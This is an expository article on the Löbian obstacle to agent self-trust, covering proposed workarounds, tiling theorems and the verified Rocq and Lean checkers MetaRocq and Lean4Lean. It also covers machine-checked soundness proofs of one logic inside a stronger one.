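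### Acting on the existence of a proof

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) starts with a machine that may take some action once it has proved a sentence A. The machine builds an assistant to search for proofs in the same theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine still cannot act, because it has established only □A, that A is provable. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it has already established that the check will succeed. The machine can be stuck in the same way without an assistant if it has proved that a proof of A exists but the proof is too long to write out.

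A designer could handle both of these cases by changing the machine's license so that □A permits any action that A permits. This change does not help if the machine has proved "A or □A" but neither one separately, or if it needs A(n) for all n and has proved only that each A(n) is provable. Letting the theory infer "A(n) for all n" in the last case would be a mistake. Let A(n) be the claim that n is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1. Any theory of the usual kind can prove that each A(n) is provable, because either a finite check confirms A(n) or the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. The inference would then give the theory a proof of its own consistency.

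A circular definition that accepts proofs of proofs to any depth is also dangerous. Suppose an action counts as acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. Then a proof that an action is acceptable makes it acceptable by definition, so by Löb's theorem T proves that every action is acceptable.

Weaver's own solution adds a new predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. Write it as Assert(A). The theory has an axiom A → Assert(A), but not the converse. It also has axioms that let Assert pass through "and", "or" and "for all", and an axiom that the theory's other axioms are assertible. An induction along the lines of any proof then establishes, inside the theory, that

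□A → Assert(A).

The license changes to match, so that whenever A permits an action, Assert(A) permits it too. All the cases above now work. If each A(n) is provable, then each A(n) is assertible, so "A(n) for all n" is assertible and the machine may act on it.

Löb's theorem does not apply because the theory never proves □A → A. The final step, from Assert(A) to doing what A permits, is part of the machine's design, not its theory. Weaver proves that this step is safe for arithmetic: if the original axioms are true, then Assert(A) is not a theorem for any false arithmetical sentence A. Consistency alone is not enough. If the original theory is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, then Assert(0 = 1) is a theorem, and the machine may do anything that 0 = 1 would permit. The designers therefore have to know that the axioms are true, the same judgment users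 of a kernel have to make. Another drawback is that applying the law of excluded middle, which asserts "X or not X" for every X, to sentences about assertibility leads to trouble.

A successor that acts for itself is harder, as Weaver acknowledges. One answer is to let the second machine only prove theorems, which makes it an assistant again. The other gives all the agents the same theory, with an infinite sequence of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each exceeding the next by one. The first agent may act if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. The second agent needs only κ₂ layers. From the second agent's code, the first can prove that the second will act only if it has proved that its action meets this condition. That proof adds one layer of assertibility, which brings the total to κ₂ + 1 = κ₁,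 so the first agent may activate the second.

A sequence of ordinary natural numbers cannot decrease forever, so this theory has only nonstandard models, in which some "numbers" are larger than every ordinary one. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as a very large unspecified number and suspects that every solution will be nonstandard in some way unless the problem changes. Squark objected that these agents also expect their chain to end. The postponement problem also returns, because Weaver's derivation works for any goal and the second agent's action may be to activate a third. Each agent is therefore permitted to activate the next one, and none of them has to press the button.

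*Working through a small tiling result*, which James Payor posted in 2025, has a similar starting point. The program proves that safety proofs for future actions will exist, rather than proving that the actions are safe. The parent's argument therefore stops at step A and never reaches step B. Payor describes the result as a proof-based agent that trusts a copy of itself with future decisions. He warns that the method is brittle and credits the idea to a comment from 13 years earlier. As in Weaver's system, someone outside has to supply the belief that what the program can prove is true.

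### Giving up one of Löb's conditions

Löb's theorem depends on a few conditions, so another strategy is to break one of them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies this strategy to epistemic logic, which replaces "provable" with "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". The counterpart of internal necessitation is positive introspection, the axiom that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it.

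Ahrenbach shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if the agent can consider self-referential sentences. The usual logic of belief has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent also believes this axiom, so by the argument that derives Gödel's second theorem from Löb's theorem, the agent believes False.

The two replacement logics drop positive introspection. In the stronger one, an agent that believes something cannot also believe that it doesn't know it. The weaker one only prevents the agent from knowing that it doesn't know it. Ahrenbach considers this realistic, because a cautious person does not think that all of their beliefs amount to knowledge. But an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of ordinary arithmetic, such as the parent in the Löbian obstacle, cannot make this change, because internal necessitation is a theorem there.

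The new logics also have a problem with knowledge, because they keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Let λ be the sentence "the agent does not know λ". If the agent knew λ, then λ would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know λ. That is λ itself, so λ is a theorem, and by the rule the agent knows it. This contradiction is the paradox of the knower, which the philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. It does not use positive introspection, so dropping that axiom blocks the derivation of Löb's theorem but does not prevent this contradiction for an agent that can form sentences like λ.

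From the 1990s on, the logician Dan Willard built consistent theories of weakened arithmetic that prove their own consistency. Gödel's theorem does not cover them because they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product, though they can confirm that 6 is the product of 2 and 3. The usual proof of Gödel's theorem turns proofs into much longer ones, and these theories cannot show that the large numbers needed to encode the longer proofs exist. Those of Willard's theories that prove every two numbers have a sum establish consistency only for a restricted style of proof, which has no general rule for reusing lemmas.

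This loss would soon affect an agent. If a successor takes n² steps to handle an input of length n, a parent using such a theory cannot prove that n² exists for every n, let alone that the successor finishes. The parent also needs more than consistency, because its argument uses reflection.

### Trust without certainty

Armstrong observed that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, which raised the hope that agents could trust themselves to a high degree instead of completely. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues described a way of assigning probabilities to sentences that gives almost exactly correct probabilities to sentences about its own values. A year later Fallenstein showed that this method leads to the procrastination paradox in nearly the same form. An agent can postpone a task forever because it assigns a very high probability to doing the task later.

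In November 2024, Demski wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that he knew of nobody else still working on tiling. A few months later, Demski and colleagues proved the first tiling theorems for agents that use updateless decision theory. Such an agent picks the best action for its situation according to the beliefs it held before it observed anything. Trust has a different meaning in this work, where an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

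Their main theorem is that, under five assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Suppose the agent is a robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron to force a certain later choice. The first assumption is that rewiring is exactly as good as pretending to use the iron and then making the same choice anyway. Pretending and then making that choice can't be better than the best combination of a present action and a later choice. The agent knows the rule it will use to choose later, so it expects its later self to do at least as well as that best combination, and rewiring gains nothing. The agent need not know which choice it will make, so the theorem allows for a later self that thinks of something new.

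Demski and colleagues acknowledge weak points in their approach. Each modification may change only one later choice, and the agent must judge the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, shows that an error in this judgment can make a modification look better by at most the size of the error. For a learning agent, the error must shrink to zero across all the choices that modifications could affect.

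The theorem concerns the agent's own expectations, so it does not show that they are correct. An agent with a harmful goal or badly mistaken beliefs could satisfy all five assumptions and would then have no incentive to correct itself.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a more realistic account of uncertain reasoning about mathematics. It treats probabilities as market prices and updates them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at bounded risk. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that it has a form of self-trust. Conditional on a later stage giving a statement a probability above 90 percent, the statement's current probability is roughly 90 percent or more. The approximation improves with time, but there is no useful bound on how long this takes. Löb's theorem does not apply, because approximate agreement never amounts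 to a proof of □φ → φ.

Demski and colleagues found that logical induction does not yet support the decision theory in their theorem. The agent is supposed to act on its original beliefs, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The agent also has to consider every state of belief it might reach, and a full description of one such state is longer than any sentence the inductor has assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that solves the second problem. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto to combine the two frameworks did not produce a tiling theorem.

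Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for a replacement for the proof checker. A checker can't assess a statement until it receives a valid proof or disproof. Their heuristic estimator would always give a best guess from the arguments it has received so far, and revise it when it receives more. Its main principle is to treat two quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, so the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime should be about 1/(ln N)². This suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs, which is the twin prime conjecture. With such an estimator, a parent could estimate from its child's code how likely the child is to fail, without using reflection.

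Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, but know of no estimator with all six. They also expect that valid arguments will sometimes make an estimate worse. Treating the primality of x and x + 1 as independent predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes with probability 1, until someone notices that one of the two numbers is always even. The reported probability leaves out the risk of missing such a connection. That risk is high for a parent and child agent that share a theory and much of their code, because a flaw that makes the child's action unsafe could also make the parent overlook it.

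## Rocq and Lean checkers verified in their own logic

Unlike the theoretical agents in these theorems, Rocq and Lean are working systems with large libraries of proofs to check. Löb's theorem allows a theory to prove that a program accepts only what the theory proves. The developers of MetaRocq and Lean4Lean set out to prove this for a Rocq checker written in Rocq and a Lean checker written in Lean. In both projects, Gödel's theorem was an obstacle to proving that the checker always finishes its computations. The MetaRocq team assumed that it does. Mario Carneiro, who created Lean4Lean, could not do the same because the assumption is false for Lean.

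### What MetaRocq proves

A checker can be correct only relative to a statement of the rules, and Rocq had no complete statement of its rules. *MetaRocq* (Tabareau, Winterhalter and colleagues, 2025) describes Rocq's reference manual as semi-formal and partial, with several papers or dissertations behind each feature. The MetaRocq team therefore wrote a formal specification of Rocq's core theory inside Rocq. They call the specified theory the Polymorphic Cumulative Calculus of Inductive Constructions (PCUIC). Its rules for typing and computation take up about 1,000 lines.

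The specification is simpler than the program that implements it. For example, Rocq's users do not have to number their universes, so the system collects constraints such as "u is below v" and checks that they do not conflict. According to the specification, the constraints are consistent if some assignment of whole numbers to universes satisfies all of them. The program instead builds a graph of the constraints and looks for cycles. "u is below v" and "v is below u" form a cycle, and no two numbers satisfy both. Once the developers have proved that the graph search agrees with the specification, they can replace it with a faster search and prove the same thing again, without anyone having to reread the rules.

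The main result is a proof that the checker is sound and complete for PCUIC, meaning that it accepts everything PCUIC's rules derive and nothing else. Sozeau, Forster and colleagues published it in the 2024 journal paper *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq*. While proving completeness, they found that Rocq's official checker rejected some things its own theory allowed, and version 8.14 fixed this.

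The specification leaves out three features of Rocq:

- the module system, which packages definitions and lets users reuse them with different parameters;
- template polymorphism, an older mechanism that lets one definition, such as the type of lists, serve in several universes;
- η-conversion, the rule that a function f equals the function that takes x and returns f(x).

Carneiro (2024) noted in *Lean4Lean* that omitting η-conversion and template polymorphism kept the verified checker from handling Rocq's standard library. The whole development is about 250,000 lines long, including 20,000 for the checker and 150,000 for theorems about PCUIC.

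### What the team assumed in 2020 and later

The first version of the checker relied on many more assumptions. In *Coq Coq Correct!*, Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues (2020) proved confluence, which means that two different ways of computing an expression can always reach a common result. They assumed most other properties of the theory without proof. By September 2025, when Tabareau and colleagues presented the state of the project, two assumptions remained.

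| Property | Meaning | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confluence | Different computations of one expression can meet again | Proved | Proved |
| Subject reduction | An expression keeps its type as it computes | Assumed | Proved |
| Validity | The type of a well-typed expression is itself well formed | Assumed | Proved |
| Principality | Every well-typed expression has a most specific type | Assumed | Proved |
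| Strengthening | Removing an unused variable does not affect typing | Assumed | Proved |
| Guard conditions | The test for safe recursive definitions behaves well | Assumed | Assumed |
| Strong normalization | Every order of computation steps ends | Assumed | Assumed |

Proof irrelevance, the principle that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal, was also on the 2020 list but is no longer on the 2025 one.

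Even standard-looking assumptions of this kind can be wrong. In 2020, Sozeau and colleagues pointed out that subject reduction fails in Rocq for co-fixpoints, which define infinite data such as endless streams. This was a known compromise from 1996, when the feature's designer had to choose between subject reduction and a type checker that always reaches an answer. Subject reduction can hold only for proofs that do not introduce co-fixpoints. Carneiro notes that the MetaRocq team also found a bug in Rocq connected with strengthening, which looks even more harmless.

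The guard conditions determine which recursive definitions Rocq allows. For functions, the basic rule is that a function may call itself only on a smaller part of its input. MetaRocq treats the guard check as an oracle, an unspecified function that returns yes or no, and assumes only that a yes remains a yes after operations such as renaming variables or computing. An oracle that accepted every recursive definition would meet those requirements, but it would let a user define x, of type False, to be x itself. The normalization assumption excludes such an oracle, so Sozeau and colleagues treat the guard axioms and normalization as a single axiom about the theory. *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq* (Tan and Forster, 2025) is part of ongoing work to replace the oracle with a real specification.

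### Where normalization enters

Suppose a function needs a list with 4 entries, and a user supplies a list whose type gives its length as 2 + 2. The checker has to decide whether the two types are equal. Its conversion test does this in three steps:

1. Compute each expression until its outermost form is visible.
2. Compare the outermost forms. If one is a function type and the other is the type of natural numbers, answer no.
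3. If the forms match, run the same test on the corresponding parts. For two function types, compare the input types and then the output types.

MetaRocq's version takes two well-typed expressions and returns either a proof that they are equal or a proof that they are not. The test calls itself, so Rocq accepts its definition only with a proof that the calls eventually end. Step 3 always moves to smaller parts, but step 1 can make an expression much larger, for example by replacing a name with its definition, so the proof can't rely on expressions getting smaller with each call.

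The normalization axiom provides another measure. The team defined an order in which an expression goes down when it takes a computation step or when the test moves to one of its parts. The axiom implies that no expression can go down forever in this order, so Rocq accepts the definition.

To run the checker efficiently, the team translates it into an ordinary OCaml program, a process called extraction. Extraction removes the types and proofs, along with the axiom. The resulting program returns yes or no, and it would run the same way if the axiom were false.

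### Why Rocq cannot prove the assumption

Normalization implies consistency, because a proof of False would compute to a final form that begins with a constructor, and False has no constructors. For Rocq, the argument also depends on subject reduction, which ensures that the final form still has type False. The argument applies only to proofs without added axioms, because a computation could get stuck on an axiom.

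Rocq can check this argument. The documentation of MetaCoq, as the project was then called, lists consistency among its results "under the assumption of strong normalization". If Rocq could also prove normalization, it would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would then be inconsistent. Sozeau and colleagues admit that nobody had stated a precise version of Gödel's theorem for Rocq's theory, but they expect the theorem to apply because its proof also works for a constructive form of arithmetic.

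The obstacle applies to the full theory. Bruno Barras proved normalization inside Rocq for an idealized, weaker calculus in the 1990s. Tan and Forster suggest that a normalization proof could eventually be possible for Rocq's own theory with a limited number of universes.

If R is Rocq's theory and N is the normalization axiom, then R + N proves that R is consistent, which R alone can't do. But R + N does not prove its own consistency. The same argument does not extend to R + N because a proof of False there might use N. An axiom has no definition to compute with, so the proof's final form could be stuck on N instead of beginning with a constructor. Adding the consistency of R + N as another axiom would create a third theory with the same problem. The theories in Fallenstein and Soares's sequence of agents follow the same pattern, with each justifying trust in the one below it but not in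 itself.

### From trusted code to trusted theory

Sozeau and colleagues aim to replace a trusted code base with a trusted theory base. Rocq's users ordinarily have to trust the kernel's code, which depends on many unwritten conditions that a later change can easily break. Developers have found an average of one critical bug in it per year. With a verified checker, users instead trust PCUIC's rules, the guard conditions and normalization, and if these are right, the checker contains no error.

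This is a better position, because a theory of 1,000 lines changes slowly and logicians can study it. Mathematicians have proved normalization for many related theories, but according to the 2020 paper, PCUIC is closer than any of them to the theory Rocq implements. The evidence that PCUIC normalizes is therefore partly by analogy.

Some code must also be trusted without verification. During the 2020 work, Rocq's extraction turned the checker into an ill-typed program, which gave the team another reason to verify extraction. They have since verified a translation into OCaml, but users of the resulting code still rely on OCaml's compiler and runtime. Rocq's official kernel, which is unverified, checked the MetaRocq proofs.

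If normalization (N) turned out to be false, the formal guarantee would be lost, because it has the form "if N, then the checker is correct". A single expression that computes back to itself would be enough to refute N in Rocq. The theory R + N would then be inconsistent and would prove every statement, including the correctness of a checker with an obvious bug.

The effect on the program would depend on why normalization failed. If the guard conditions let through a circular proof of False, the theory would be inconsistent, and even a checker that followed the rules perfectly would accept a proof of anything. Sozeau and colleagues say the implementation might be wrong then, but Rocq's theory would have a much more serious problem.

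The other possibility is that some expressions compute forever while the theory stays consistent. The checker would then hang on certain inputs, but that alone is no reason to doubt the proofs it accepts. Tabareau and colleagues state that the checker's verification uses normalization "exclusively for termination of the conversion test". But the weaker guarantee, that accepted proofs are correct even if the checker sometimes hangs, cannot be stated in MetaRocq's theorem because the definition of the test already depends on N. Lean's developers have to accept this second possibility.

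### A Lean proof that computes forever

In 2020 Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand published a counterexample to normalization for theories like Lean's. Carneiro's version of it fits in a few lines. Let T be the proposition "for every proposition p, p implies p", and let id be the obvious proof that a proposition implies itself. The example has two ingredients:

- δ takes a proof z of T. It applies z to the proposition T → T and its proof id, which gives a proof of T → T, and then applies that proof to z. So δ is a proof of T → T.
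- ω takes any proposition A together with a proof of A, and returns δ relabeled as a proof of A. So ω is a proof of T.

The relabeling is legitimate because Lean has an axiom that propositions that imply each other are equal. A and T → T are both provable, so they imply each other. Now apply ω to the proposition T → T, its proof id, and ω itself:

ω (T → T) id ω ⟶ δ ω ⟶ ω (T → T) id ω ⟶ …

In the first step, ω relabels δ from T → T to T → T. The two labels are the same, so the checker drops the relabeling. The second step applies δ to ω, which restores the original expression.

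The loop needs three features of Lean together. A proposition such as T can quantify over all propositions, including ones built from T. Any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal. A proof that two types are equal can take part in computation. PCUIC lacks the second feature, so this counterexample does not apply to it.

None of this makes Lean inconsistent. The looping expression is a proof of T, which is true and also has a simple proof. Carneiro had already used a model built from sets in 2019 to show that Lean's theory is consistent if ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals is. That argument does not need normalization, but it does not directly cover some features Lean has gained since. The loop can still cause trouble outside proofs. Carneiro uses it to build a number that should equal 1, and Lean never finishes the computation that would confirm this.

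### How Lean4Lean stops

Carneiro therefore gave the checker a limited amount of fuel, a counter that starts at 1,000. Of the checker's four central functions, one compares expressions, two compute an expression's outermost form, and one works out types. Each nested call to one of these functions uses a unit of fuel, except where the calls already move to smaller parts of an expression. When the fuel runs out, the checker stops with an error. This makes termination trivial to prove. Lean's official kernel already had time and depth limits in many places, and a limit of 1,000 is enough for all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

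Lean4Lean's guarantee is therefore narrower than MetaRocq's, because it covers only what the checker accepts, while MetaRocq's also covers rejections. The published version of Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* specifies that if the comparison function runs on two well-typed expressions without an error and returns "true", the expressions are equal under Lean's rules. The specification guarantees nothing about runs that end in an error or return "false". A stronger guarantee about "false" would be impossible, because equality in Lean's theory is undecidable and its checker is necessarily incomplete.

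The MetaRocq team first proved theorems about a checker that still lacks some of Rocq's features, while Carneiro first matched the official Lean kernel's features and left most of the proofs for later. Lean4Lean was the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. In Carneiro's 2024 tests on one processor core, Lean4Lean checked Mathlib and its dependencies in 59 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for the official C++ kernel. It was 20 to 50 percent slower across the libraries tested.

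Lean4Lean closely follows the C++ kernel's code, so a flaw in one usually exists in the other. Lean4Lean is stricter in a few places. Both kernels use fast built-in arithmetic for natural numbers, but only Lean4Lean first checks that the definition named `Nat.add` describes addition. It also does not support a feature that lets compiled code decide a proof step, which Carneiro calls "unsound by design".

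### Correct acceptance without normalization

In *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?*, Lennon-Bertrand (2025) answers whether trusting an accepted proof requires MetaRocq's central assumption by treating each guarantee separately. The study uses a smaller type theory, with functions, pairs, natural numbers and one universe, and covers two conversion tests, one guided by types and one that, like the tests in Rocq and Lean, ignores them. Lennon-Bertrand wrote both as programs that might run forever, so that their definitions do not depend on normalization, and then proved in Rocq which properties of the theory are enough for each guarantee.

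| Guarantee | Sufficient properties of the theory |
|---|---|
| An answer of "equal" is right | Injectivity of type constructors |
| An answer of "not equal" is right | Injectivity of type constructors and of other expressions |
| The test always answers | Injectivity of type constructors, and normalization |

Injectivity of type constructors means, for example, that if the function types A → B and A′ → B′ are equal, then A equals A′ and B equals B′. It also means that types of different kinds, such as a function type and the type of natural numbers, are never equal.

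To see why acceptance depends on this, suppose the types Nat → Nat and Nat → Bool were equal but Nat and Bool were not. Let f be the function that always returns 3. It has type Nat → Nat, so it would also have type Nat → Bool, and f(0) would have type Bool. But f(0) computes to 3, which is not a member of Bool. A checker that computes while checking could therefore turn a well-typed expression into an ill-typed one, and its answers from then on would be meaningless.

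Unlike normalization, injectivity does not imply that the theory is consistent, so Gödel's theorem does not rule out proving it. The MetaRocq team derived injectivity for PCUIC from confluence, which they proved without using normalization. The guarantee that the checker terminates therefore depends on assuming normalization, but the correctness of what it accepts does not. The consistency that normalization implies is a property of PCUIC's rules and does not show that the checker follows them.

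Lennon-Bertrand points out that a program that never answers still satisfies the first two guarantees, just as a checker that rejects everything is correct by definition. Even reasonable programs can differ in how often they answer. Suppose a variable x has a type that computes forever. A test that ignores types accepts at once that x equals x, while a test guided by types starts computing the type and never finishes. Lennon-Bertrand therefore also proved that the programs answer "equal" whenever their own comparison rules allow it. Lean4Lean's successful run through Mathlib serves a similar purpose, although it is a test and not a theorem.

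For an agent that acts only on proofs, correct acceptance is a more urgent guarantee than termination. Step A of the parent's argument uses it to infer from the child's action that a proof of the action's safety exists. If the child's checker accepts a bad proof, the child may overwrite the file, whereas a checker that runs out of fuel only makes the child miss an opportunity. Termination starts to matter when the parent also has to show that the child will get something done.

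### What remains unproved for Lean

Lean4Lean does not need normalization, but two claims about Lean were still conjectures when Carneiro published. These were injectivity of type constructors and unique typing, which says that any two types of the same expression are equal. Carneiro's 2019 work on Lean's theory contained proofs of both, but one of the technical lemmas was wrong. The proof sorted typing facts into numbered levels to avoid circularity between typing and equality. It required that substituting a level-3 fact into a level-2 fact give a result at level 3, the larger of the two, but in general the result is only at level 5, their sum. Lean's consistency is unaffected because it can be proved without these claims, but Carneiro says the checker's correctness proof needs them in some form.

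Carneiro reports that, with those conjectures left open, the main body of the checker is verified and all four central functions meet their specifications. The verification covers checking an expression against a fixed collection of earlier definitions, but not yet adding a new definition to the collection, which any real use of the kernel requires.

Carneiro calls inductive types the largest remaining gap on the theoretical side. A user declares an inductive type by listing its constructors, and the kernel then generates a recursor, a general function for recursion and induction over the type, along with rules for how it computes. Lean4Lean does this for every kind of inductive type that Lean allows, including a type of trees in which each node holds a list of further trees. But there is no specification of what the kernel should generate, so the code can't yet be proved correct. This gap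 affects even the small theorem `swap`, because Lean defines "and" as an inductive type. Rocq's recursion works differently, but the corresponding part of MetaRocq is the guard oracle, so the rules for recursion still lack a full specification in both projects.

The verification is incomplete, but it has exposed a serious bug in Lean's official kernel. Lean stores a 20-bit number with each expression to record which variables occur in it, and the kernel uses this number to skip unnecessary work. Carneiro tried to prove that the number was always right and could not, because a large enough expression makes it overflow. When that happened, the code printed an error message and continued with the value 0, which means "no variables".

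Carneiro worked backward from the failed proof and found a way to exploit a variant of this flaw in universe levels. Wrapping a variable level u about 16.8 million times in the operation "maximum of 0 and this" produces a level that still equals u. But the kernel treats it as containing no variable, so it gives the same result for u as for any other level v. This makes all universes equal, including the universe of propositions and the one that contains `Nat`. Since any two proofs of a proposition are equal, 0 would then equal 1. Lean's developers fixed the bug by making the program crash when the overflow occurs.

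Even after the repair, Lean4Lean's proofs assume that the stored number is always right. This assumption is refutable in Lean's logic, because the number never exceeds 20 bits and some expressions would need more. A running kernel would crash before it could build such an expression, but the logic has no way to account for the crash. For now, then, the correctness proof depends on a false axiom, which could in principle be used to prove anything. The danger is small in practice because the axiom fails only for unreachable inputs, but readers have to check for themselves that the proofs don't rely on the cases where it fails.

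In the January 2026 keynote *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro reported that large parts of the Lean4Lean checker were verified, but that nobody had yet formalized the proof that Lean's theory is sound. This became more pressing during the year, as AI models found a series of bugs in Lean's checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that Lean4Lean's theory was still unfinished in the summer. By early December, AI was rumored to have completed it, but nobody had published the result. By then Breitner, rather than wait, had built another verified checker, con-leche.

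## Proving one theory sound inside another

Users of a verified checker must still decide whether to believe the theory it implements. By Gödel's theorem, that theory can't prove itself sound, but a stronger one can prove it sound. The stronger theory can also prove reflection for the weaker one, which step B of the parent's argument requires. Researchers have machine-checked such proofs for HOL and for parts of Rocq's theory, and Carneiro worked one out for Lean. These proofs show how much extra strength a theory needs to prove another sound.

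### HOL with and without infinity

HOL has two basic types, bool for truth values and ind for unspecified individuals, and builds function types from them. Its axiom of infinity states that some function from ind to itself never repeats an output but misses at least one member of ind. Adding one is such a function on the natural numbers, because it never gives 0, but no such function exists on a finite type.

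Since HOL cannot prove its own consistency, Harrison proved two similar results in HOL Light in 2006:

- HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with an extra axiom, I, proves that full HOL is consistent.

Both proofs build a model, which assigns a set to every type and a member of that set to every term. The type bool gets a set with two members, and A → B gets the set of all functions from A's set to B's set. Harrison proved that each of HOL Light's ten inference rules derives only true statements from true ones in the model. Every theorem is therefore true in the model, and because False is not true in it, HOL has no proof of False.

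The model needs one set with enough room for the sets that represent all the types. Without the axiom of infinity, ind can have a single member. Then ind → bool has 2 members, bool → bool has 4, and every other type is also finite. Any infinite type has room for all of them, and HOL has infinite types. With the axiom, ind is infinite, ind → bool is larger, (ind → bool) → bool is larger still, and HOL cannot prove that any one of its types has room for the whole series. Axiom I supplies such a type, which is larger than the natural numbers and larger than the power set of any set smaller than itself. ZF already proves that a set of this size exists, so Harrison considers the axiom unproblematic. The proofs with and without the axiom of infinity are otherwise identical until the last step, which shows that the larger model satisfies that axiom.

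Neither result covers exactly the theory that HOL's users rely on. Harrison still found them reassuring, because almost all bugs in HOL implementations had involved renaming variables, and such bugs cause a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. For example, a function might receive a truth value x, ignore it, and return a different variable that is also named x but has an unspecified type α. If a user replaces α with bool and the kernel doesn't rename either variable, the two become the same variable and the function returns its input. Harrison's proof covers a detailed model of the code that prevents this.

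A bug in HOL Light could also have made it accept a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had met elsewhere would affect this one proof. HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but a very different internal design. Harrison's model left out definitions, which let users add new constants and types. Ramana Kumar and colleagues later extended the soundness proof to cover them.

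Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *HOL in HOL*, proved new versions of both results in Isabelle/HOL and examined where the extra strength becomes necessary. Ordinary HOL can prove the consistency of the infinite list of statements "there are at least n individuals", one for each n. Any proof of a contradiction from this list would be finite, so it could use only some of the statements, say those up to n = 50. A model with 50 individuals makes all of those true, so no such proof exists. Ordinary HOL can give this argument for every n at once, which covers the whole list. The argument fails for the axiom of infinity, which is a single statement with no finite model. Benzmüller and Kirchner conclude from Gödel's theorem that no other argument in ordinary HOL can prove the consistency of HOL with infinity and choice.

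The extra strength is modest by the standards of set theory. In Benzmüller and Kirchner's model, the set for each type lies within finitely many power-set steps of the natural numbers, far below the first inaccessible cardinal.

### One more universe

In Rocq, the extra strength comes from universes. In *Coq in Coq*, Barras and Werner (1997) first took normalization as an axiom, as MetaRocq does, and then proved it for the Calculus of Constructions. This calculus is a part of Rocq's theory that lacks inductive types and the infinite hierarchy of universes. They extracted a small certified checker from the result.

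Barras (2010), in *Sets in Coq, Coq in Sets*, built models out of sets, as Harrison had done. Barras wrote a library of set theory in Rocq and used it to model the Calculus of Constructions and two extended versions of it, one with an infinite series of universes and one with natural numbers. These models depended on assumptions about sets, and Barras then tried to derive most of them from Rocq's own types. This gave a way to compare the strength of set theory with that of Rocq's type theory.

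The Rocq file *Library EnsUniv* links universes to logical strength. It defines two copies of the type of sets, with small sets at a lower level and big sets at a higher one. It then gathers all the small sets into one big set, U, and proves that U is a Grothendieck universe, which means that the usual operations on sets in U never lead outside it. U can therefore serve as a model of the lower level, so the higher level can prove the lower one sound.

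A theory with n universes has no type large enough to model its own top universe, so a consistency proof for it needs at least n + 1 universes. Sozeau reports that Barras proved strong normalization for a large fragment of Rocq's theory with universes. This makes the fragment consistent relative to an intuitionistic version of ZF with inaccessible cardinals.

### Lean measured against set theory

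Set theorists also have a scale of strength, the number of inaccessible cardinals they add to ZFC. Werner's *Sets in types, types in sets* (1997) connected the two scales by translating set theory into type theory and vice versa. Every level of either scale lies below some level of the other.

To translate set theory into type theory, Werner represented each set as a tree whose branches lead to the trees of its members. The empty set is a tree with no branches. A tree with one branch to the empty set and a tree with two such branches both represent {∅}, because order and repetition do not matter in a set. Werner checked this translation in Rocq.

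The hardest axiom to translate is replacement, which states that if a rule assigns exactly one y to each member x of a set, these y's also form a set. The tree for that set needs a function that produces each y. A proof that exactly one y exists does not supply the function, because Rocq and Lean mostly forbid building data out of proofs. An axiom of choice does supply it, and with choice, a type theory with n + 2 universes can interpret ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. Kirst and Smolka's *Large Model Constructions for Second-Order ZF in Dependent Type Theory* uses excluded middle and a related principle to build models in Rocq with exactly n Grothendieck universes, for every n.

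Carneiro's 2019 model of Lean, which con-leche's consistency proof also uses, does the reverse, turning types into sets. A true proposition becomes a set with one member, a false one becomes the empty set, and each universe becomes the collection of all sets below some inaccessible cardinal. Carneiro proved that every expression belongs to the set for its type. Since the set for `False` is empty, no expression can have that type.

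*CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) proves that Lean's theory, with just two universes above `Prop`, can show ZF consistent from excluded middle alone. Without choice, the theory had seemed likely to be much weaker than ZF. The proof takes about 2,000 lines of Lean and uses no axioms, since excluded middle is a hypothesis of the theorem.

The method depends on an exception to the ban on building data out of proofs. If a user proves that a recursion ends, Lean lets the recursion produce data, including sets. Lean can also form a set that equals a given set s if a proposition P is true and is empty otherwise, without determining whether P is true. Carneiro combined these two features into a recursion that can compute a set from a description of it. Either this works often enough to give replacement for all the tree-like sets, or it fails at some stage of the hierarchy that is already a model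 of ZF, so ZF is consistent in both cases.

ZF, if consistent, therefore cannot prove this small part of Lean consistent. So a parent that reasons in ZF could not approve a child that uses Lean with two universes and excluded middle, even if the child's designers had removed choice to make its theory easier to trust. It is an open question whether the proof can also do without excluded middle.

These results compare only the consistency of theories, and a consistent theory can still prove false statements. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved a stronger result, that Lean and ZFC with inaccessible cardinals have exactly the same theorems about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. If Lean accepted a proof of the twin prime conjecture, a mathematician who believes in those cardinals should accept the conjecture too. The same applies to the claim that a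 program never overwrites a file, because it can be expressed as a statement about natural numbers.

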